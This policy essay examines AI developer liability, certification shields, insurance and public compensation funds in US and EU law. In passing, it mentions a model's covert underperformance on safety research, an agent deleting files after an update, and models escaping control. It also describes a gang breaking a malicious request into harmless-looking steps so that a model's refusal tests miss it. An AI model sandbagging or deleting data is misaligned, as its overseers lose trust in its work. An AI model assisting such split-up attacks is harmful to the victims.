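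The 2026 amendments also made the monitoring duty less precise. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans, but now only has to publish guidance by 2 September 2027.

These duties also depend on providers reporting honestly. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter argues that the most demanding obligations on frontier developers rest on the companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. The AI Office's repeated questions to OpenAI and Anthropic support this argument, because months after the first incidents its staff were still trying to establish how many there had been.

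## Should certification protect an AI developer from lawsuits?

Some American bills would protect a developer from certain lawsuits if it meets a safety framework, which the EU's AI Act does not do. So far, none of the three states that regulate frontier models (the most capable AI models) has enacted such a bill.

The best argument for protecting certified developers from lawsuits is that it could persuade developers to accept stricter checks than they face now. The drawback, as with any complete compliance defence, is that a protected developer has little reason to look for hazards the standard missed.

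### Three state laws that leave injury claims alone

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. These firms must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Broadly, this is the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of property damage, because a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime on its own or escaped control.

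The table draws on the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's unofficial copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
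| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Injury claims under other law | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

All three laws provide that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Someone hurt by an AI system can still sue its developer for negligence or for a defective product, and none of them makes compliance a defence. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a mother go ahead with product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide.

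Injured people cannot sue for a breach of the state laws themselves. New York and Illinois expressly exclude such claims, and California leaves the penalties to its Attorney General. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, an argument it will want to make whenever a criminal has misused its model.

The published frameworks could still help a claimant, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law in all three states, and the document is evidence of which dangers the company knew about. But this also gives developers a reason to promise little. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of topics, and New York requires detail on how it "handles" them, but no state sets a maximum level of risk, so each company in effect writes its own standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*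 (2026), by John Bailey, defends this kind of law as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to avoid fixed limits, but their absence means a framework can leave out a hazard without breaking the law.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the Act and how well its internal controls work, but does not certify that any model is safe. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as PIP did with TÜV, though Illinois bars payment that depends on the result, and neither firm may have a financial interest in the other. A developer with a clean report would probably show it to a jury. A bad report might be more useful to a claimant, since the developer must keep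 the unredacted version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Incident reports are harder to get. All three states exempt them from public records laws, so an injured person would have to sue first and then ask the court to make the developer hand over its copies.

### Defences tied to a recognised framework

Texas and Colorado linked a legal defence to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

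The Texas law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of deliberate abuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially followed NIST's framework or a similar one. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so the defence does not apply to an injured person's claim. The older Texas presumption in favour of makers who met a federal safety standard would not help AI developers either, because it covers only mandatory standards and NIST's framework is voluntary.

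Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company using such a system could have demonstrated reasonable care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. No company used that route, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original law was due to start. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

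The replacement law drops both the duty of care and the defences attached to it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this matters less than it seems because the new duties, mainly to notify people and offer human review, are clearer. This is sensible, since a firm most needs a compliance defence when its duty is too vague for it to tell in advance whether it has done enough.

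Colorado limits developers' liability in a different way. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the company using its system, and the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to in a contract. An employer that ranks job applicants with a general chatbot may therefore bear the whole loss if nobody sold the chatbot for hiring. Neither company can pass its liability under the law to the other by contract.

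### A shield for the largest disasters

While Illinois legislators were working on SB 315, they were also considering SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would have done nearly the opposite. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026).

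The bill covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it and published a report on the model would have been liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness.

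The threshold would have stopped victims from suing in the cases where a careless developer had done the most damage. If the developer's model had seriously injured 99 people, they could have sued, but if it had seriously injured 100, none of them could have.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's own tests, thresholds and precautions, and nobody outside the company had to approve it. Alternatively, a developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice or let a federal agency test its models. Following the Code could have barred the claims of a thousand injured people in Illinois, although it does not create a presumption of conformity in Europe.

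A developer would not have needed to publish anything for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. The exception would have applied when a new hazard was hardest to see. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed from an earlier model in its covert underperformance on safety research.

SB 3444 missed its committee deadlines in March, April and May. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee where it had started, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July.

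California's SB 813 proposed that private organisations certify AI models and that owners of certified models be protected from claims over injury and property damage. *Who's Liable for AI Harms*, a Material Tech newsletter article, argues that the bill would remove companies' main incentive to make sure a system is safe before release, and so would require a great deal from the certifiers. In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, which has no such protection.

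### What Congress could take away

The federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, although those laws have been converging on published safety frameworks. Six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, Illinois and others were increasingly doing so, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz wants a moratorium on state AI laws.

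A federal moratorium on state AI regulation could block injury claims, depending on its wording, even though those claims rest mostly on judge-made law that is much older than AI. In *Riegel*, the US Supreme Court treated the duties behind a patient's injury claim as state "requirements", which federal law displaced. If Congress barred states from imposing requirements on AI developers, companies could make the same argument. Injured people might then lose claims over AI systems that had not gone through the thorough federal review that Riegel's catheter received.

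Two Senate bills from 2025 address AI developers' liability. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from claims over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using AI, if the developers publish technical information about their models. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court.

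Some opponents of special rules for AI would leave the matter to ordinary law. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that singling out AI for heavier penalties would deter people from using it and favour large companies over start-ups. Lyons was criticising extra liability, but the principle that AI doesn't need its own liability rules also counts against giving developers extra immunity.

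### Private certifiers and a safe harbour

The main proposal for private certification comes from the policy researcher Dean Ball. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that government authorise and oversee several competing private bodies. A frontier developer could choose to have one of them certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from injury-law claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

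Ball's shield is much narrower than the ones in the two state bills.

| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Claims it would bar | Examples of claims it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, or a federal agency that tests its models | Critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Smaller disasters |
| California SB 813 | Private certifiers designated by the state | Injury and property damage from certified models | Discrimination |
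| Ball | Competing private certifiers authorised by government | Harm from customers' misuse | Faults in the model itself, civil rights, consumer law |

Ball's shield would not apply to the agent in the previous section that deleted files after a routine update, because no customer misused it. The shield would apply if an extortion gang used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the gang, if the gang could be found, but not the developer.

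Ball argues for this partly because developers change their models almost weekly, and many of the legal thresholds that decide which models to regulate missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed their ability to extra training after the main run. He therefore wants certifiers to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They might check its training data for planted weaknesses, its defences against attempts to bypass its safeguards, and its monitoring for illegal requests. He doubts that a single government regulator could keep up, and wants several certifiers so that they can try different approaches. They could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking competition law if they share it directly.

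He is also sceptical that injury claims can do this job while the technology is changing so fast. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* raises similar doubts, because society has not yet settled what to expect of AI and judges without technical expertise could shape its development in unintended ways. However, judges also had to rule on hip implants and pyrite after hearing experts contradict each other. Those cases were slow and expensive, but they often brought out facts that no certificate contained.

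A certifier that wants customers has a reason to be lenient, as the PIP and Grenfell cases suggest. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom, and his proposal includes safeguards against it, including government oversight of certifiers. But because his certificate would also protect a developer from lawsuits, it would be worth more to the developer than PIP's was to PIP, and certifiers would face more pressure to be lenient.

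Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies should remain responsible for misuse, just as nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. The paper also argues that voluntary standards can have legal force without a new law. American courts consider whether a developer acted reasonably, so a jury can already judge it against NIST's framework, and a developer that followed the framework can cite that in its defense.

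The effect of shielding certified developers from lawsuits depends on how much liability for misuse they face today. American courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime unless the crime was foreseeable. If developers would usually win such cases anyway, victims lose little from the shield, but few developers will accept stricter checks to get it. If developers would often lose, many will sign up, and victims will give up valuable claims. Ball's proposal works best in between, when developers fear lawsuits that victims would rarely win. That may well be the situation now, but a few large verdicts could change it.

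Under a weaker version of the idea, courts would only presume that a certified developer took reasonable care. The hospital could still sue, and would win if it proved that the developer had been careless.

### Shavell's argument for using both

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when society should control a risk through regulation and when through liability. Shavell points out that a company usually knows more about its own risks than a regulator does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. But rules set in advance work better when the company could not pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue.

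He concluded that most dangerous activities need both safety rules and liability, and that meeting the rules should not by itself free a company from liability. Otherwise, no company would do more than the rules required, even if its activities were riskier than average.

Suppose a certified AI system has a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm. An extra precaution that the standard omits would cost $0.5 million and cut the chance to 1%. The precaution is worth taking because it lowers the expected harm from $2 million to $1 million, a reduction worth twice its cost. Assume for now that a liable developer pays for any harm its system causes, even if the developer was careful.

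| Developer | Expected cost if it skips the precaution | Expected cost if it takes it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded from claims | $0 | $0.5m | Skips |
| Liable, able to pay in full | $2m | $1.5m | Takes |
| Liable, with only $30m in assets | $0.6m | $0.8m | Skips |

The shielded developer saves $0.5 million, and the public bears an extra $1 million of expected harm. State penalties would not change its decision, since it has broken no rule. The law gives it no reason to take the precaution, though it might do so anyway to protect its reputation or because its engineers insist.

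The small developer skips the precaution because it can lose no more than the $30 million it owns, even in a $100 million disaster. Under these assumptions, any developer with less than $50 million would also skip it. Removing the protection from lawsuits would not change this. Only a better standard or a rule requiring the developer to insure for the full amount would help.

American negligence law gives a slightly better result, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Kierans and colleagues note that in the case of the tugs without radios, the court compared the cost of a working radio with the cost of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a $0.5 million precaution worth $1 million was careless. The small developer would then compare $0.6 million in expected liability with the $0.5 million cost of the precaution, and would narrowly choose to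 take it. With less than $25 million in assets, it would skip the precaution under this rule too.

A standards committee may reasonably leave out this cheap precaution if it cannot tell riskier developers from safer ones. Another developer's system might have only a 0.2% chance of causing the same harm, which the precaution would cut to 0.1%. That developer would spend $0.5 million to prevent $0.1 million of expected harm. If the standard omits the precaution, liability makes the riskier developer take it.

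The example also supports the other side. If juries usually awarded three times the real harm, a developer would pay up to $3 million for a precaution that prevents $1 million in harm, or keep a useful system off the market. Ball's supporters can fairly argue that nobody yet knows how juries will treat AI. But it is just as possible that developers would pay too little. If victims sued and won only half the time, a developer that always had to pay when they won would expect to lose $1 million whether or not it took the precaution. The applicants rejected by the hiring tool would probably win far less often than that.

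At the scale of the disasters in SB 3444, even the largest developers have the same incentive as the small one. If every figure were multiplied by 10,000, a company worth $300 billion would skip a $5 billion precaution against a $1 trillion catastrophe. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) therefore expect such risks to need special liability rules and government backstops. Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to find more money for victims, but SB 3444 would have left them with less.

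### Four designs, and who bears the missed hazard

Legislators can give a certificate four different effects in a lawsuit, and there is already an American example of each.

A certificate may not help a company defend a lawsuit. In 2023 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a verdict against a scaffold maker, even though the trial judge had barred the company from telling the jury that its scaffold met industry and federal standards. The court reasoned that the jury should judge the product itself rather than its compliance with standards.

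In most states, a certificate is evidence of care that the jury can accept or reject. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product meets mandatory federal safety standards, but the plaintiff can rebut that presumption. Makers of medical devices with premarket approval have full immunity from claims over an approved design.

In the example of the hospital and the extortion gang, suppose the certifier's standard tested whether the model refused to write well-known kinds of malicious code. The gang split its attack into small steps that looked harmless, and the model helped with each one. The committee had not thought of this tactic, but the developer could have spotted the pattern in its own records.

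| Effect of the certificate | What the hospital must do | Who bears a hazard the developer could have found | Who bears a hazard nobody could have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prove carelessness | Developer | Hospital |
| Evidence of care | Prove carelessness and persuade the jury that the certificate missed the problem | Developer, less often | Hospital |
| Rebuttable presumption | Overcome the presumption with evidence, most of it in the developer's files | Developer if the hospital can afford the fight, otherwise hospital | Hospital |
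| Full immunity | Nothing would help | Hospital | Hospital |

The last column is the same in every row because American negligence law does not hold a company liable for a danger that nobody could have foreseen. If a risk from frontier AI is unforeseeable, the injured person bears it whatever legislators decide about certificates. Europe's new product liability rules are slightly more favorable to people with physical injuries, because the developer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

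The choice of design therefore matters for hazards that the committee missed but the developer could have found. These may be the most common hazards in AI, since the developer has usage records and the committee has only published research.

Full immunity is the hardest design to defend because it depends most on the standard being adequate, and the tests for AI are still too immature to support that. The case for immunity is strongest for a closely reviewed product like the medical device in Riegel v. Medtronic, which the maker could not change without permission, whereas a frontier AI developer can update its model whenever it chooses.

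The presumption is harder to judge. It would reward a developer for submitting to a demanding check, whereas treating certification as evidence of care offers only a weak reward, and it would still let a claimant prove that the standard was inadequate. But that proof takes experts and access to the developer's files, so for an individual with modest losses the presumption may be as bad as immunity. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring developers who receive the presumption to disclose their records to claimants.

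It could also limit the presumption to the hazards the certifier actually tested. The developer in the example would then have the presumption for familiar malicious code but not for attacks split into harmless steps, so it would still have a reason to look for those attacks. The EU's presumption of conformity works this way, at least on paper, and an English judge took the same view in the case of the broken hip stem. The limit is easy to apply when a certificate lists its tests. But a certificate for good risk management in general, like the ones developers can buy now, nominally covers every hazard without being based on tests for any particular one, and a court would have to decide whether the presumption applies.

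## Can insurance or a public fund cover what a standard missed?

Insurance can pay victims when a developer has run out of money, and it works well for accidents that happen independently. It works poorly when a standard is inadequate, because one mistake in the standard can make every certified product fail at the same time.

### A thousand policies and one flaw

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to firms with certified AI systems, and each system has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year. On average the insurer pays $10 million a year, or $10,000 per policy.

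If the systems fail for unrelated reasons, the insurer's yearly total stays fairly close to its $10 million average. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3 million. The insurer would pay more than $20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand.

If all 1,000 systems passed the same test, and the 1% is the chance that the test missed a hazard that shows up this year, the expected loss is still $10 million. But the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

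| | Unrelated failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10m | $10m |
| Standard deviation | About $3m | About $100m |
| Money needed for a one-in-200-year loss | About $20m | $1bn |
| Break-even price per policy | About $11,000 | About $109,000 |

Insurance regulators typically want a company to hold enough money for a loss expected once in 200 years. Premiums cover the average loss, and investors supply the rest. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the insurer in the second column has to earn $99 million a year for them on top of the $10 million in claims. Few firms would pay $109,000 for cover that pays out $10,000 on average.

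Selling more policies does not help an insurer with a shared flaw. If failures are unrelated, doubling the number of policies to 2,000 doubles the expected loss but raises the standard deviation by only about 40%. With a shared flaw, the possible loss becomes $2 billion. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, says an insurer can balance the hurricane risk of homes in Florida with homes in Ohio, but distance gives no such protection against a cyberattack.

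Real groups of policies fall somewhere between the two columns, and certification probably moves them towards the second. A good standard removes many of the mistakes that firms make separately, so a larger share of the remaining risk comes from what the committee overlooked. Firms' use of the same models adds to this shared risk. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. They also report that most firms that build on these models keep a backup from another provider, but a backup is little use if both models passed the same inadequate test.

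### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers were covering AI unintentionally, through older policies that never mentioned it. As of March 2026, those policies accounted for more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. Many insurers then began excluding AI from those policies.

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026 (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products or completed work. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed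 excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover over a mere allegation that it used AI.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. A lawyer quoted by Jergler said in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the exclusions. AI Central's *The coverage gap* points out that exclusions take effect when a policy is renewed, without a legislative vote, and that a European firm with an American insurer can face the same wording.

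In October the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers have instead started to state that their ordinary policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

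Insurers also sell dedicated AI policies, such as the one Cowbell launched in November 2026 for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). But Allen puts the highest limits on such policies at $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI's total cover at a reported $300 million or so. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while coverage of a third group depends on how a court would read an old policy. Someone injured by an AI system may not learn which group their case is in until after they have sued.

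### Cover that comes with a certificate

Some insurance policies depend on certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which has 51 requirements and outside testing every quarter. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that insurance from Lloyd's of London covers the customers of a certified agent if it fails in one of the ways AIUC-1 aims to rule out.

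An insurer that writes a standard has a better incentive to correct it than most standards bodies do. CEN loses no money if it overlooks a hazard, whereas an insurer that pays claims has a reason to read the accident reports and revise the standard.

However, if a policy pays for the failures that a standard is meant to prevent, it may not cover a failure that nobody thought to include in the standard, depending on the wording of the contract. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer may also refuse a claim if the certified firm no longer met the standard when the accident happened.

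### The case for letting insurers lead

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, is the fullest argument that insurers can make AI safer as well as pay for its accidents. Three of its authors, including Trout, have a disclosed interest in the conclusion because they work for AIUC.

One proposal is for insurers to pool data on incidents, help write detailed standards, test customers' systems repeatedly and charge safer firms less. According to the proposal, this would let them sell policies with limits in the billions by 2030. The reasoning is that an insurer pays for accidents but also loses customers if its demands are pointless, so it has reason to want a standard that is strict where strictness helps. The Institute for Law & AI notes that once an insurer has sold a policy, it benefits directly from any further reduction in risk.

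Some precedents are encouraging. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists shared claims records and used them to write safer procedures. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training must have contributed. Cyber insurance is less encouraging. Insurers kept their data to themselves for years, and an insured firm still recovers only 28% of its losses in the average breach.

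Trout and colleagues also warn legislators against rewarding certification too early. A law that gives certified firms a legal defence carries the risk that "a premature, slow-to-update, or unhelpful standard gets locked into law". An injured person would then have to challenge both the standard and the statute. They reject blanket immunity for certified firms, which would also remove much of the demand for liability insurance.

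For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying models. That is sensible for an insurer, given the arithmetic above, but it means the best private plan on offer would at first leave out many of the shared failures. They expect private insurers to manage catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but almost none above $50 billion.

### The American nuclear pool

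The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover a major reactor accident, and utilities would not build reactors without that coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and required money to be available for victims.

The owner of a large US reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a briefing from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the total coverage at more than $16 billion.

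Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so nobody has to keep $15 billion idle, but the delay hurts victims. Each reactor's payments are capped at $24.7 million a year, or about $2.3 billion a year across 95 reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, collecting the whole layer would take nearly seven years.

Victims can still sue, and after a serious release of radiation they generally do not have to prove carelessness, but they cannot collect more than the pool contains. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but the Act does not say where the money would come from. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978, partly because of that promise.

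No accident has exhausted the first layer of the American nuclear liability scheme. Insurers paid roughly $70 million over the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the size of the American pool, so the scheme's record is little evidence of how well it would cover a disaster of that size.

### The American vaccine fund

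In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several American makers out of the market. Congress responded by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in a 1986 law. The program addresses a problem similar to that of an inadequate standard, because a correctly made, fully approved vaccine can still injure a few of the people who receive it.

The money for the vaccine injury fund comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. Makers pay the tax and pass it on to buyers. A family applies to a federal court that specialises in claims against the government, and does not have to show that anyone was at fault. The fund pays for care and lost earnings without limit, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the family's lawyer even if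 the claim fails.

| | Nuclear pool | Vaccine fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Reactor owners, mostly after an accident | Vaccine buyers, through a tax on each dose |
| What is capped | Total payments, at about $16bn | Pain and suffering, and death, at $250,000 each |
| Right to sue | Kept, but only up to the cap | Fund first, and no claim over a vaccine's design |
| Largest test | Three Mile Island, about $70m | More than $5bn in total, spread over decades |

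In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars all lawsuits claiming that a vaccine should have had a safer design. A family that rejects the fund's decision can still sue over a faulty batch or a poor warning.

The programme has handled a steady flow of separate injuries rather than one sudden loss. When Covid vaccines arrived, the government put them under a different scheme with narrower benefits, so the largest vaccination campaign in American history did not test the fund. The programme also relies on its own standard, a table of injuries and the time within which each must appear. The court presumes that the vaccine caused any injury that matches the table. For any other injury, the family has to prove the cause, so people hurt in a way nobody expected have the hardest claims here too.

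### Would either one suit AI?

Several proposals are modeled on nuclear liability law. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests making AI developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit, without proof of fault. Developers would have to carry insurance, and no one else in the supply chain could be sued. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also draws on the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law.

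Collecting the money after the accident suits a shared flaw because it avoids the idle capital that made the policies in the second column so expensive. But the nuclear pool divides the bill among 95 reactors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Ten developers would each owe about $1.6 billion to match the pool's second layer. The largest firms could pay that, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, though smaller ones might go bankrupt. The same flaw could also hit several contributors at once, just when the pool needed their money.

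Even $16 billion may not be enough. Trout and colleagues estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty software update, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. A law would also have to define an AI accident. A radiation release from a licensed plant is fairly easy to identify, but if an AI agent deleted files at thousands of firms over several weeks, lawyers could argue for years about whether that was one event, much as insurers argued over whether the attack on the Twin Towers was one event or two.

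A fund like the vaccine programme would suit smaller and more frequent physical injuries, such as the melanomas that the certified software missed in the earlier example. An annual levy of 75 cents on each of 100 million subscribers would raise $75 million a year. The fund would not help the rejected job applicants unless legislators included financial losses, which the vaccine fund covers only when they follow from an injury.

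The main objection to both models is that they weaken the incentive to take care. A developer liable for the full harm would take the $0.5 million precaution from the earlier example, which prevented $1 million of expected harm. If ten developers shared every loss equally, each would save only $0.1 million by taking the precaution, and so would skip it. A flat tax per user gives no reward for care. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised a similar worry in her dissent in *Bruesewitz*, that no one would make vaccine makers keep up with safer designs.

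The nuclear industry found a partial answer after Three Mile Island. Reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents became much rarer. This system operated alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant, whereas no American agency can shut down an AI developer merely because its safety work is poor. Trout and colleagues contrast the nuclear system with the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which they describe as a plain subsidy, citing evidence that it made the insured less careful.

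A pool covering AI losses could charge a developer more if its own system caused the loss, and could let members inspect each other. Shavell's argument for combining liability with safety rules also applies here, because a pool with neither would mostly protect careless firms.

The objection is somewhat weaker than it looks because governments often end up paying anyway, as Ireland did with its grants for crumbling homes and England did before its cladding levy began. By then they have little to bargain with. A scheme agreed in advance can require inspections and incident reports in return for public money. It can also promise to compensate people who are harmed, whether or not the product met its standard, which is the only kind of promise that covers a hazard the standard missed.

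Legislators who are not ready for that could start by measuring the problem. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how the terrorism programme makes insurers estimate each year what they would lose in a hypothetical attack. A similar exercise could measure how many of an insurer's policies depend on the same model or certificate, a figure that nobody now collects.
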